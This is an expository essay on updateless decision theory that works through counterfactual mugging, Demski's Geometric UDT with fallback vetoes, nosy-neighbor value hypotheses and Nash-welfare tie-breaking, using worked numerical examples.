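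Garrabrant's idea that one's possible selves own shares of one's money explains the limit of a half. Before the toss, the self who will see heads and the self who will see tails each own $250. The heads self gives Omega its entire $250. The tails self would like to bet against heads at the same odds, risking $250 to win $2.50, which cancels $2.50 of the payment and leaves a net payment of $247.50. A better offer from Omega reduces the cancelled amount, but the heads self never has more than $250 to give.

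One commenter asked why Demski used repeated requests when a single mugging with higher stakes might make the same point. Demski replied that the post connected several ideas in a messy way. Repetition helps an agent learn what problem it faces, and a long record of honest offers makes Omega more believable, but the bargaining argument doesn't depend on repetition.

The formula supports this reply. If Omega came once and let the agent choose how much to hand over, at $100 of reward per dollar, the agent would hand over the same $247.50. If the agent instead had to take or leave a single offer at even odds, the most it would pay is twice the ideal share, here $495, which follows from rearranging the threshold for a single request. The agent would therefore accept a single offer of $40,000 for $400.

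In the original story, the requests never end. Suppose the agent earns the same amount every week in both worlds and values each world by its total income, discounted over time as in Demski's setup. Under the formula, the agent then gives up at most 49.5% of its income. Someone who earns more than about $202 a week therefore pays Omega $100 every week forever, as UDT does. Someone who earns $150 a week gives up at most $74.25 a week on average, and so skips about a quarter of the payments. The product rule therefore doesn't support the view that the hundredth payment is foolish even for someone who can easily afford it.

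### How a fair coin comes to count as 1 in 101

Demski remarks that if the weights on hypotheses come from a bargain, a fair coin might not count as 50–50. For an agent that multiplies across worlds, an extra dollar in a world matters in proportion to the world's probability divided by the wealth already there. In the five-request example, the agent starts with $500 in both worlds, so heads has a weight of one half. That weight falls to 3.7% after one payment, 1.4% after two and 0.65% after three, and it would be zero after five.

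At the ideal 2.475 payments, the agent has $25,250 in the rewarded world and $252.50 in the mugged one. A dollar therefore matters 100 times as much in the mugged world, and the weight of heads is 1/(1 + 100) = 1/101. The agent stops there because Omega's offer only breaks even at that weight, where a 1/101 chance of gaining $10,000 offsets a 100/101 chance of losing $100. This weight depends only on the sizes of the payment and the reward. An agent with more money, or one that thought heads 90% likely, would pay more before reaching it.

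The agent still believes that the coin is fair, with a one-half chance of heads before the toss. Giving an expected-value agent a prior of 1/101 on heads would not be enough to reproduce this behavior. That agent would be indifferent among never paying, paying twice and paying five times, so the weight is consistent with the bargain but does not determine it.

### A bribe from the lizards, and a threat

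Demski asks whether bargaining could justify mostly ignoring Lizard World because it is "too greedy" and a fair prior should not concede much to it. No one in the discussion worked this out, but the product rule gives a definite answer for a single request. If the agent has $500 in every world, we can compare the reward the lizards must offer to make it refuse Omega on Earth.

| Probability of Lizard World | Agent that averages | Agent that multiplies |
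|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 | $1,549 |
| 1% | $490,050 | about $2 × 10^63 |

At even odds, the lizards need a smaller bribe to sway the agent that multiplies, because a few thousand dollars is a large proportional gain to someone with $500. But when Lizard World is improbable, the case that worried Demski, the bribe has to be enormous. The same resistance to huge, unlikely rewards protects the agent from a Pascal's mugger.

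The advantage of multiplying disappears if the lizards, unlike the ones Demski describes, give no rewards but take everything from anyone who would pay Omega. Paying would then leave the agent with nothing in Lizard World, so it refuses even if it gives Lizard World a probability of only one in a trillion. An expected-value agent with $500 would ignore a threat that unlikely.

### Five coins instead of one

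Demski told the same commenter that repeated muggings on one coin are less tempting than muggings on different coins, and that the toy calculation supports this. The published figures cover only the single coin, so we need to calculate the figures for different coins. Suppose Omega tosses a new coin on each of its five visits, asks for $100 on each tails, and pays $10,000 on each heads if the agent would have paid had that toss landed tails.

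There are now 32 equally likely worlds, one for each sequence of heads and tails. If the agent always pays, it loses all $500 when all five tosses land tails. That world has probability 1/32, but its value is zero, so the policy scores zero. The agent can avoid this by refusing to pay its last $100. This matters only when the first four tosses land tails and the agent has $100 left. It would then refuse a fifth request, so it gets no prize if the fifth toss lands heads.

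| Tosses | Worlds (of 32) | Always pay | Pay except with last $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tails | 1 | $0 | $100 |
| Heads on the fifth toss only | 1 | $10,100 | $100 |
| One heads, among the first four | 4 | $10,100 | $10,100 |
| Two heads | 10 | $20,200 | $20,200 |
| Three heads | 10 | $30,300 | $30,300 |
| Four heads | 5 | $40,400 | $40,400 |
| Five heads | 1 | $50,500 | $50,500 |

The score for the cautious policy is

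(100² × 10,100⁴ × 20,200¹⁰ × 30,300¹⁰ × 40,400⁵ × 50,500)^(1/32) ≈ $17,300.

Never paying scores $500, and no other policy scores more than $17,300. Demski's intuition is right. With one coin, the agent stops after giving Omega $200, and its best policy scores $2,480. With five coins, it gives up as much as $400 when its luck is bad.

Always paying has an expected value of $25,250 whether Omega tosses one coin or five, so averaging treats the two cases the same. The agent that multiplies gives up $14,850 of that expected value with one coin but only about $309 with five. When all the payments depend on one toss, half the probability is on a world where the agent only loses money. Separate tosses spread the gains over nearly every world, so multiplying and averaging lead to almost the same policy.

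The exception for the last $100 is still a little odd. An agent that starts with $502 would pay all five times, because it would have $2 left even after five tails. So the extra $2 makes it willing to pay up to $500 instead of $400.

### What the mugged world gets in return

Demski points out a problem with calling any of this a bargain. People bargain because each can gain, but in counterfactual mugging the mugged world only loses when the agent pays, and the rewarded world has nothing to offer in return. Demski suggests we "vaguely imagine" the mugging as part of a larger agreement between hypotheses.

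Such an agreement is easy to construct if a second Omega asks for $100 on heads and rewards the agent on tails. The agent would then pay $100 and receive $10,000 in each world, so both worlds would gain from the agreement. But Nesov includes no second Omega and stipulates that nothing else depends on the agent's answer.

The footnote avoids the difficulty by assuming that each party would have nothing if negotiations failed. In bargaining theory, what a party would get without a deal is its best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA, and the policy that leads to that outcome is the *fallback policy*. Nash's method multiplies the parties' gains over their BATNAs, so a BATNA of $0 makes all $500 available for bargaining. This assumption is convenient but strange, because if the two worlds failed to agree and the agent refused Omega, it would still have its $500 in each.

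How much the agent pays depends on the BATNA. The 2024 example sets it at $0, which leads to two payments. If each world could instead count on $300 without a deal, only $200 would be open to negotiation. The mugged world would give up 49.5% of that, or $99, so with whole payments the agent would pay once. If each could count on the full $500, any payment would leave the mugged world worse off, so the agent would pay nothing. Demski's 2025 proposal measures gains relative to what an updateful agent would get, which in this case is the $500.

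### Whether a compromise is possible

Martín Soto doubted that any general compromise between learning and updatelessness exists. Six months earlier, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) had drawn on Soto's joint work with Demski to argue that a fully satisfactory way of being updateless looked unlikely. In the exchange under Demski's post, part of which appears in *All of Martín Soto's Comments + Replies*, Soto argued that an agent can't avoid choosing between updating, which lets others exploit it by making it learn certain things, and not updating, which may leave it committed to a bad prior forever. Deciding to update only on "which beliefs I endorse" doesn't help, because someone could punish the agent for that update too.

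Demski answered that an agent could accept Omega's offer a limited number of times, or some fraction of the time, to get some of the benefit of being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one world. The agent could then "have some cake and eat some too". Soto replied that someone with five cakes can eat some and keep others but can't do both with any single cake. Demski saw no conflict between this and the original claim.

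They were partly talking about different things. Soto described the compromise as being updateful about some requests and updateless about others, which fits an agent that learns late. The agent in the table, however, is updateless about all five requests. It refuses three of them because of what it knew before the toss, and would have agreed in advance to refuse them. The example therefore shows a limit on how much the agent sacrifices in one world for another, but it does not address Soto's dilemma. An agent with the wrong prior would still apply the product rule to that prior, whatever it observed.

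Soto concluded that researchers should study which updates are safe given the priors humans have and the world we live in, rather than look for a solution that works for every prior and environment. Demski preferred to keep proving results under simplifying assumptions and then relax them, arguing that the main picture often survives, as much of Newtonian physics did under general relativity.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, replied on December 12, 2025, according to *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, which links to the reply. Kosoy agreed that an agent cannot both learn and be perfectly updateless, and compared the problem to that of irreversible traps. An agent that avoids every action that is dangerous according to its prior will never find out which of those actions are safe.

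Kosoy thinks an agent should be updateless about physics but learn about logic. On a straightforward reading, such an agent would keep paying when Omega uses a coin, but would eventually stop when it uses a digit of π. An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning, as Demski defines it, would eventually stop paying in both cases. Kosoy believes that a formal condition from this line of work implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it.

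## November 2025: Geometric UDT and refusal measured from a fallback policy

In the 2024 calculation, the agent gives Omega $200 of its $500 because each world is assumed to have nothing if the bargain fails. In November 2025, Demski turned the bargain into a general rule and replaced that assumption. Under *Geometric UDT*, each party's fallback is whatever an updateful agent would get for it. An updateful agent refuses to pay Omega, so the mugged world's fallback is to keep all its money, and paying even one cent would make it worse off. An agent can therefore refuse however rich it is, even when no world's value is near zero.

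### Measuring gains from a fallback

Demski combines Nash's bargaining solution with Dai's UDT to model some of the ideas about open-minded agents that Macé and colleagues had proposed. The agent first divides its prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, each of which can contain many worlds. It then works out what an updateful agent would do in every situation and takes this as the fallback policy, π_b. Demski suggests using an evidential theorist that updates, or an agent that picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. In both cases, a hypothesis gains more control over the fallback as it becomes more probable. Finally, the agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

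Π [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)],

where the product runs over the hypotheses and E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the expected utility of following π if Hᵢ is true. Each bracket is one hypothesis's gain over the fallback.

Like Garrabrant's nested rule, this formula averages within each party and multiplies across parties. Subtracting the fallback policy's value makes the choice of zero irrelevant, because adding a million to every value leaves every gain unchanged. But the answer now depends on the choice of fallback.

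The formula also needs to require that no gain is negative, a condition Demski leaves out. A commenter pointed out that if there are two hypotheses and a policy is much worse than the fallback for both, the two losses multiply to a large positive number and the formula selects that policy. Nash's method normally rules this out because, as *unpacking geometric rationality* describes it, each party discards every option that would leave it worse off than its fallback before anyone multiplies the gains. The condition gives each party a *fallback veto* over any policy that leaves it worse off than the fallback policy would.

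Demski also offers a version that raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability, P(Hᵢ). This makes the result depend less on how the agent divides its prior. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses can share 90 units of gain. Maximizing the plain product gives each of them 45. If one hypothesis is split into two identical halves, it gets 60, because its gain counts twice in the product. With the exponents, each half has an exponent of one quarter, and the split returns to 45 each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out the same property in a similar proposal, where the parties are the moral theories a person finds plausible.

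The same commenter worried that the exponents would favor improbable hypotheses if gains were below 1. This isn't a problem, because we can change the units to make all the gains larger without affecting the ranking.

### Puppies and rainbows

Demski's motivating case is an AI that has to learn what humans value. One reason to want such an AI to follow UDT is that it would not want to rewrite itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that an agent that chooses its whole policy by UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its success depends only on its outward behavior. But learning human values seems to require updating on evidence, which UDT never does.

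In the comments on *In defense of open minded UDT*, cousin_it doubted that there was a conflict. Suppose one envelope contains $100 and opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation can reveal which is which. If an AI that follows UDT has time, it runs the computation and opens the one with $100, because acting on the result is its best policy. If it doesn't have time, it opens neither, since guessing would lose $4,950 on average.

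Demski replied with an example that the 2025 post develops. Humans value either rainbows or puppies, with even odds, and a superintelligent AI can find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Filling it with the one they don't value is worth nothing. *Geometric UDT* gives the averages below. The last two columns apply its formula with matching as the fallback, since an updateful AI would find out what humans value and make it.

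| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Average | Gains over fallback | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0, −90 | 0 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 | −100, 0 | 0 |
| Match what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100, −90 | +9,000 |

Ordinary UDT chooses to match, as cousin_it expected. Without the condition on negative gains, Geometric UDT would make the opposite of what humans value, the worst of the four policies. The condition rules out every policy except matching.

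In the second version, the two hypotheses are what Demski calls *nosy neighbors*, a term from Diffractor, who discovered the problem. A nosy rainbow hypothesis counts rainbows in both universes, including the one where humans value puppies. A utility function can only score the world it is given, but that world can contain facts about other worlds. For example, someone in the puppy universe might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow universe. Even without a simulation, mathematics includes descriptions of both universes, or good approximations of them, and a person can care about mathematical facts. Demski gives the example of someone who cares about patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system, whether or not any computer is running it.

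Suppose each hypothesis cares about the other universe exactly as much as its own.

| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Average | Gains over fallback | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 | +100, −90 | −9,000 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 | −100, +90 | −9,000 |
| Match what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Make the opposite | 100 | 90 | 95 | 0, 0 | 0 |

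Ordinary UDT now makes rainbows everywhere, even after overwhelming evidence that humans value puppies. This resembles counterfactual mugging because the puppy-lovers give up everything so that rainbow-lovers who don't exist can have more. Demski acknowledged in 2024 that someone comfortable with UDT might call nosy neighbors "just counterfactual muggings" and see no problem.

Geometric UDT rejects rainbows everywhere, as Demski intended, but it doesn't single out matching. Every extra rainbow helps one hypothesis and means one fewer puppy for the other, so neither can gain without the other losing. Making the opposite of what humans value ties with the fallback, as does filling half of each universe with rainbows and half with puppies. Demski describes the hypotheses as trading, with the puppy-maximizer making some rainbows in exchange for some puppies, but no trade in this example would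 benefit both.

The tie breaks if each hypothesis values things in the other universe at a fraction *k* < 1 of what they would be worth in its own. Matching is then the only policy left, because each hypothesis would need to gain more than one unit in the other universe to make up for losing one in its own, and they cannot both do that. Ordinary UDT stops matching once *k* exceeds 0.9, because 50(1 + *k*), the average for rainbows everywhere, then exceeds 95. The AI therefore learns human values over a wider range of *k* under Geometric UDT, but in this example the extra range is only from 0.9 to 1.

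A commenter argued that rainbows everywhere is the right answer, because if neither hypothesis's values depend on which universe it is in, there is no point finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources. Demski agreed that this would be right if "half rainbows, half puppies" described what humans want. But he argued that if it describes their uncertainty about their true values, Geometric UDT is better by those values, whatever they are.

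That claim is too strong for this example. If humans have nosy rainbow values, rainbows everywhere is worth 200 to them and the fallback only 100. Demski makes a better argument in an earlier draft of the reply: making only rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe if humans love puppies. This supports guaranteeing a minimum value under every hypothesis, even though this lowers the average somewhat, and people who prefer the higher average can reject it.

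Another reader suggested telling the AI to care only whether its actual output matches what it learns about humans. Demski had already written in the post that human values may well be nosy, which is a reason to hesitate over any fix that ignores nosy values.

### Heads and tails as separate parties

Demski's 2025 post does not apply the formula to counterfactual mugging, but the calculation is short. Suppose heads and tails are separate hypotheses. An updateful agent refuses Omega, so refusing is the fallback. Compared with refusing, paying gains $10,000 in the rewarded world and loses $100 in the mugged one. A loss relative to the fallback in either world rules out a policy, so the agent refuses.

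The agent's wealth doesn't appear in this calculation. Under the product rule, an agent with $100 refuses and one with $102 pays, but under Geometric UDT with this division, even a billionaire refuses. The agent would not give up one cent on tails for a trillion dollars on heads, because a larger prize only increases a gain that was already positive.

Demski and colleagues had compared UDT to a utilitarian who maximizes the total welfare of their possible selves and would give up $10 in one world for $100 in another. Geometric UDT lets each self refuse any policy that would leave it worse off than the fallback policy.

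Geometric UDT still isn't updateful, even when every world is its own hypothesis. In the variant where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, paying gains $9,900 in both worlds, so Geometric UDT pays, while an updateful agent refuses. Insurance could also change the answer in Nesov's case, but the insurer would have to cover the full $100 on tails, whereas the product-rule agent with $100 was willing to end up with only $2.

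The result also depends on how many choices the agent considers together. If one Omega asks for money on tails and another asks on heads, a loss in one world blocks each payment when the agent considers it alone, but both worlds gain if the agent makes both payments. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same dependence in Nash's method. In their example, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between funding work on extinction risks and helping homeless people. She gives equal credence to two moral theories that disagree about both choices. One puts most weight on where the money goes, and the other on the killing. Under Nash's method, Jenny should toss a fair coin for each choice if she takes them separately. If she takes them together, she should fund the extinction work and let the two die, because each theory then gets its preferred option on the choice it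 weights most.

Demski's formula ranks complete policies, so in principle it considers all of a person's choices together. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that nobody can model all their choices at once, so a usable theory should give similar answers when people consider their choices in smaller groups. Someone who applied Geometric UDT to one request at a time would refuse both Omegas.

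With separate coins, the fallback veto is much stricter than the zero veto. When Omega tossed five coins, the product-rule agent with $500 paid in every case except when it was down to its last $100. If each sequence of tosses is a separate hypothesis, Geometric UDT never pays. To earn a first reward, the agent must be willing to make a first payment, which it never recovers if every toss lands tails. With 50 coins, an agent that always pays loses money only if all 50 land tails, and that sequence blocks the policy even though its probability is about one in a quadrillion.

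Demski's choice of fallback leads to complete refusal, but a different fallback would lead to a different answer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, so no fact settles what would happen without an agreement. They consider using the worst result available to each party as the fallback. In the mugging, the mugged world's worst result is losing $100, and the rewarded world's is getting no prize. With this fallback, an agent that can randomize pays half the time if its chance of the prize equals its probability of paying.

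### How the prior is divided

The analysis of the mugging so far assumes that heads and tails are separate hypotheses. If each hypothesis instead contains both results of the toss, as it would if the hypotheses were about human values, paying gains each of them the usual $4,950 on average. No hypothesis loses by this, so there is no veto and the agent pays. If a single hypothesis contains every world, Geometric UDT maximizes expected utility under the prior, as ordinary UDT does.

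Weighting by probability helps when someone splits a hypothesis into identical copies, but not when they split heads from tails. That split turns one gain of $4,950 into a gain of $10,000 and a loss of $100, and the exponents can't make a policy with a negative gain acceptable.

Putting the coin inside each hypothesis may not be enough either. If a hypothesis gives heads a probability *q*, the expected gain from paying under that hypothesis is 10,100*q* − 100, which is negative when *q* is below 1/101. An agent that treats "Omega's coin has two tails" as a separate hypothesis therefore refuses. The hypothesis that Omega asks for the money but never pays out would also make the agent refuse, because paying would have an expected loss of $50. Nesov's story excludes both possibilities, but the broad priors Demski has in mind would include them. To pay Omega, the agent must group such possibilities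 with enough favorable worlds.

The same problem arises in Demski's Lizard World. The lizards reward updateful behavior, so the agent gets their reward under the fallback policy. If Lizard World is a separate hypothesis, paying Omega on Earth would lose that reward, which rules out paying. Ordinary UDT ignores the lizards if their reward is small or they are improbable enough. Under Geometric UDT, a reward of one cent in a one-in-a-trillion Lizard World is enough to stop the agent from paying. Demski considers the proposal imperfect but thinks it addresses the problems he raised in 2024. The lizards can't make the agent do worse on Earth than an updateful agent would, so the proposal succeeds in that respect, but they can easily stop the agent from doing better.

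In Parfit's hitchhiker, the result is that the hitchhiker is left to die in the desert. Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time, and we treat "driver right" and "driver errs" as separate hypotheses. An updateful hitchhiker refuses to pay once in the city, so refusing is the fallback policy.

| Hypothesis | Refuse in the city (fallback) | Pay in the city | Gain from paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver right (99%) | $0 | $999,000 | +$999,000 |
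| Driver errs (1%) | $1,000,000 | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

A policy of paying saves the agent 99% of the time and is fatal only if the driver makes a mistake, but the agent rejects it because of that 1% hypothesis. If one hypothesis covers both cases, paying raises the expected value from $10,000 to $989,010, so the agent pays.

A.H.'s repair for zeros made the product rule favor paying, but it would not help here, because the veto comes from a loss, whatever value we give to death. If dying were worth $900,000, a policy of paying would still lose $100,000 under the hypothesis that the driver errs.

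A zero-value world doesn't create a fallback veto on its own. In Cowen's bet on a second Earth, no evidence arrives before the agent must choose, so an updateful agent that maximizes expected value accepts, and accepting is the fallback. Refusing would deprive the winning world of the second Earth, so that world vetoes refusal.

| Case | Product rule | Geometric UDT, one hypothesis per world | Geometric UDT, one hypothesis in all |
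|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging, agent with $100 | refuses | refuses | pays |
| Mugging, agent with $1,000,000 | pays | refuses | pays |
| Omega asks on heads and tails | pays | pays | pays |
| Hitchhiker, driver 99% accurate | tie | refuses | pays |
| Cowen's second Earth | refuses | accepts | accepts |

Demski does not propose dividing the prior this finely. His example divides it by what humans value, but the post gives no general rule for choosing the hypotheses. His later essay *Coherent Care* (Demski, 2026) suggests dividing worlds according to the agent's moral uncertainty, meaning its uncertainty about what it might care about. An agent with no moral uncertainty follows ordinary UDT, while Demski expects an agent that treats every fact as morally relevant to act in a completely updateful way. Such an agent may refuse to pay Omega because it wants utility in the real world, which makes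 how the coin really lands part of its moral uncertainty.

The proposal gives a reason for the refusal, since a person who cares only about the world they are actually in would keep their money when mugged, while one who cares about all the worlds alike would pay. It also gives a reason for grouping the hitchhiker's worlds together, because it is hard to see why someone who wants to survive would treat the driver's possible mistake as a moral question.

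However, the claim about completely updateful behavior isn't quite right if the rule is still Geometric UDT. When Omega asks on both heads and tails, the agent pays even under the finest division. Demski gives a reason for this in *Coherent Care*, arguing that the parts of a single agent should not work against each other, as they do when another policy would serve them all better. Refusing both requests fails this test, but refusing Omega in Nesov's case passes it when heads and tails are separate parties, because paying would leave one of them worse off. Demski says the details of this picture are unsettled.

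### Honest and fair priors

Demski claims that an agent following Geometric UDT still maximizes expected utility, although not under the prior it started with. The argument relies on the chosen policy being *Pareto-optimal*, which means that no other policy is better for one hypothesis and at least as good for the rest. (The argument can fail when some hypotheses in a larger set are exact opposites, since every policy may then have a product of zero.)

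According to the complete class theorems, any Pareto-optimal policy maximizes expected utility under some prior. Demski's 2018 essay *Complete Class* presented these theorems as a foundation for Bayesian decision theory that depends more purely on consequences than the usual axioms do. We can see why they hold for two hypotheses by plotting each policy as a point, with its value under one hypothesis on the horizontal axis and its value under the other on the vertical axis. If the agent can randomize, these points fill a region with no dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge, where we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the relative weight of the two hypotheses, and scaling these weights to sum to one turns them into a prior.

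Demski calls the prior found in this way the *fair prior*, and the agent's original prior the *honest prior*. The honest prior, which defines the fallback, can lead an ordinary UDT agent to ignore the true hypothesis completely, as when the AI makes rainbows for people who love puppies. The bargain that produces the fair prior never selects a policy that leaves any hypothesis below its fallback.

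To see how much the two priors can differ, we need a case where both hypotheses can gain. Suppose the puppy universe in the nosy neighbors example has room for twice as many rainbows, so rainbows there are worth 200 to the rainbow hypothesis. All the other values stay the same.

| Policy | Rainbow hypothesis | Puppy hypothesis | Average, honest prior | Average, fair prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match what humans value (fallback) | 100 | 90 | 95 | 93.1 |
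| Always rainbows | 300 | 0 | 150 | 93.1 |
| Geometric UDT's policy | 150 | 112.5 | 131.25 | 124.1 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 | 124.1 |

The best policy under Geometric UDT is to make only puppies in the rainbow universe, and to fill three-quarters of the puppy universe with rainbows and the rest with puppies. The gains are 50 and 22.5. If humans turn out to value rainbows, the AI makes none, and the only rainbows that count for them are the ones it would have made in the puppy universe. The guarantee therefore applies to a hypothesis's value across all the universes that count toward it, and a hypothesis may still get nothing in the universe where it is true.

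The fair prior follows from the gains. When the agent maximizes the product, a small improvement for a hypothesis counts in proportion to its probability divided by its gain so far, so at equal probability the hypothesis that has gained less gets more weight. Here the honest prior gives each hypothesis 50%, and the weights are in the ratio 1/50 to 1/22.5. The fair prior therefore gives the rainbow hypothesis 9/29, or about 31%.

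As the last column shows, making only puppies does equally well under the fair prior, even though it produces no value if the rainbow hypothesis is true. The fair prior is therefore consistent with the bargain, but the agent still has to look at the gains to choose between the tied policies. Similarly, an agent that refuses Omega because of a fallback veto acts like an expected-value agent that gives heads a probability of at most 1/101, although it still believes the coin is fair.

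Demski also says that Geometric UDT satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, whereas Garrabrant's geometric rationality does not, and calls the connection between the two "a bit weak". Yet both use a product of averages, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that choosing by Nash's product violates independence, one of those axioms. In one of their examples, James wants to give to charity but is torn between a theory that favors fighting poverty and one that favors helping animals. If he gives the theories equal credence and the fallback is the worst result for each, Nash's method ranks splitting the money evenly above giving it all to either cause. It ranks tossing a fair coin to decide which cause gets all the money as highly as the even split. But if giving everything to one cause is as good as giving everything to the other, independence requires the coin toss to be exactly as good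 as either.

The two claims are compatible because Demski's is about the one policy the agent ends up following, which some prior always justifies if the policy is Pareto-optimal, while Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's is about how choices fit together when the options change. The fair prior also changes with the options. If the puppy universe loses its extra room for rainbows, matching becomes Pareto-optimal. The prior that justifies it gives the rainbow hypothesis 9/19, or about 47%, instead of 31%, although nobody has learned anything about what humans value.

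An agent that chooses a single policy for its whole existence needs only one fair prior, and can then act as an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. An agent that reapplies the rule to each new set of options may use a different prior each time, and its choices taken together may not satisfy the axioms.

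## Since November 2025: objections to the veto and ways to weaken it

Near the end of *Geometric UDT*, Demski points out a flaw in the proposal. If two hypotheses have exactly opposed utilities, any gain for one over the fallback policy is a loss for the other. The fallback veto forbids losses, so both gains must be zero, which makes the product of gains zero for every permitted policy. The agent then has no reason to choose a policy that would help all the other hypotheses and harm none.

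Demski gives no figures for this, but we can add such a pair to the rainbow and puppy hypotheses. Suppose that only statues matter under two further hypotheses, with more statues being better under one and worse under the other, and that statues take no room from rainbows or puppies. When the puppy universe has room for extra rainbows, the best trade between the rainbow and puppy hypotheses gives them gains of 50 and 22.5.

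| Policy | Rainbow gain | Puppy gain | More statues | Fewer statues | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A tenth of the best trade | +5 | +2.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best trade | +50 | +22.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best trade, ten extra statues | +50 | +22.5 | +10 | −10 | −112,500 |
| Rainbows everywhere, ten extra statues | +200 | −90 | +10 | −10 | +1,800,000 |

The veto excludes the last two policies, and the other three tie. The formula would do worse without the veto. Any change in the number of statues makes the product of the last two gains negative, so the agent could get a positive score only by also harming either the rainbow or the puppy hypothesis.

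A reader asked whether a single conflicting pair spoils the whole bargain, and Demski confirmed that it does. Raising each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability doesn't help, because gains of zero stay zero. A pair with a probability of one in a billion therefore has the same effect as a pair with a probability of one half, much as one world with zero value under every policy makes all policies tie under the product rule.

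Demski adds that hypotheses that are only approximately opposed also cause problems. Suppose both statue hypotheses also like gardens very slightly, and gardens take a share *x* of the surplus from the trade. The rainbow and puppy gains are proportional to 1 − *x*, and the statue hypotheses' gains are proportional to *x*. The product is proportional to *x*²(1 − *x*)², which is highest when *x* is one half. Gardens get half the surplus even though the two hypotheses barely care about them, because the scale of each party's utility doesn't affect which share maximizes the product. Probability weights reduce this share to 2% if each statue hypothesis has a probability of 1%. But if the interest in gardens disappears, every score falls to zero again.

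### Counting the parties who can gain

Researchers on fair division have a standard way to break such ties. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, consider goods that can't be split, such as furniture in an inheritance. Their rule, *maximum Nash welfare*, picks the allocation with the highest product of utilities. A user of Spliddit, a website that divides goods, had complained that when three people valued five items equally, the site gave one person three items and the others one each. Every division totals five items, but a more even one has a higher product (2 × 2 × 1 = 4) than the site's (3 × 1 × 1 = 3). Spliddit adopted the rule in 2016.

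If there are fewer goods than people, someone always gets nothing, so every product is zero. In that case, Caragiannis and colleagues find the largest group of people who can all get something at once, then maximize the product within that group.

This works well for the statues. If no hypothesis may fall below the fallback, the largest group that can gain is the rainbow and puppy hypotheses, and the agent chooses their best trade, which has a product of 50 × 22.5 = 1,125. It doesn't help in what Demski calls the extreme case, where every hypothesis has an exact opposite. No hypothesis can then gain without another losing, so the group is empty and the agent keeps the fallback. Demski expects this case to be common with machine learning.

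The two steps don't change the verdict on counterfactual mugging either. If heads and tails are separate parties, only heads can gain from paying, and only if tails loses. The group is again empty, so the agent refuses to pay.

We could instead let the agent ignore losses outside the group. Heads would then form a group of one and the agent would pay, but it would pay $100 even if the prize were one cent. Caragiannis and colleagues don't face this problem because a person who receives no furniture has zero and can't have less, whereas a world left out of Demski's bargain can lose everything it has.

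Fair division also provides a new argument for the zero veto. In *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) consider every rule that scores an allocation by a continuous, increasing function of people's utilities. They show that, for any *k*, only maximum Nash welfare guarantees that anyone who envies another person would stop if up to *k* goods were removed from the other person's share. Even when *k* is a thousand, a rule of this kind that meets the guarantee must rank any allocation that leaves a person with nothing below every allocation that gives everyone something.

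The proof starts with a very large number of identical goods. Fairness requires a nearly equal split, so the rule must score that split at least as high as any other. A small transfer from it multiplies one person's utility by slightly more than one and another's by slightly less. Celine and colleagues chain many such steps to show that doubling one person's utility while halving another's can't change the score, so the score depends only on the product of the utilities. If an allocation leaves someone with nothing, they raise each zero to a small positive number, chosen so that the product is half that of a rival allocation without zeros. Raising a utility can't lower the score, and the improved version still ranks below the rival, so the original must too.

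This is a strong argument for the zero veto among people who will all exist and can compare what they received. Applying it to the mugging requires treating possible selves as people with the same kind of claims, an assumption Garrabrant's critics reject. The theorem also covers only cases where everyone can get something. In other cases, as Celine and colleagues note, the product needs an extra tie-breaking rule.

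### Leaving out the least likely hypotheses

For the extreme case, Demski himself suggests that the policy should be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, which designers would choose so that it very probably includes human values. He doesn't say how probable this must be. To test the idea, suppose the coalition must have a total probability of at least 95%, only its members have a veto, and the agent, where possible, leaves out hypotheses that would block a bargain.

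| Case | Geometric UDT | Largest group that can gain | 95% coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging, heads and tails separate | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Hitchhiker, driver 99% accurate | refuses | refuses | pays |
| Rainbows and puppies, with statue hypotheses at 1% each | no preference | trades | trades |
| Every hypothesis has an equally likely opposite | keeps the fallback | keeps the fallback | no coalition without opposites |

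In the mugging, heads and tails each have a probability of one half, so the coalition must include both, and tails keeps its veto. In the hitchhiker problem, the coalition can leave out the 1% hypothesis that the driver errs, so the hitchhiker pays and has a 99% chance of survival. The coalition can also leave out a one-in-a-trillion Lizard World, which then no longer stops an agent from paying Omega if each remaining hypothesis includes both results of the toss. When Omega tosses 50 coins, the coalition can leave out the one sequence in which all of them land tails.

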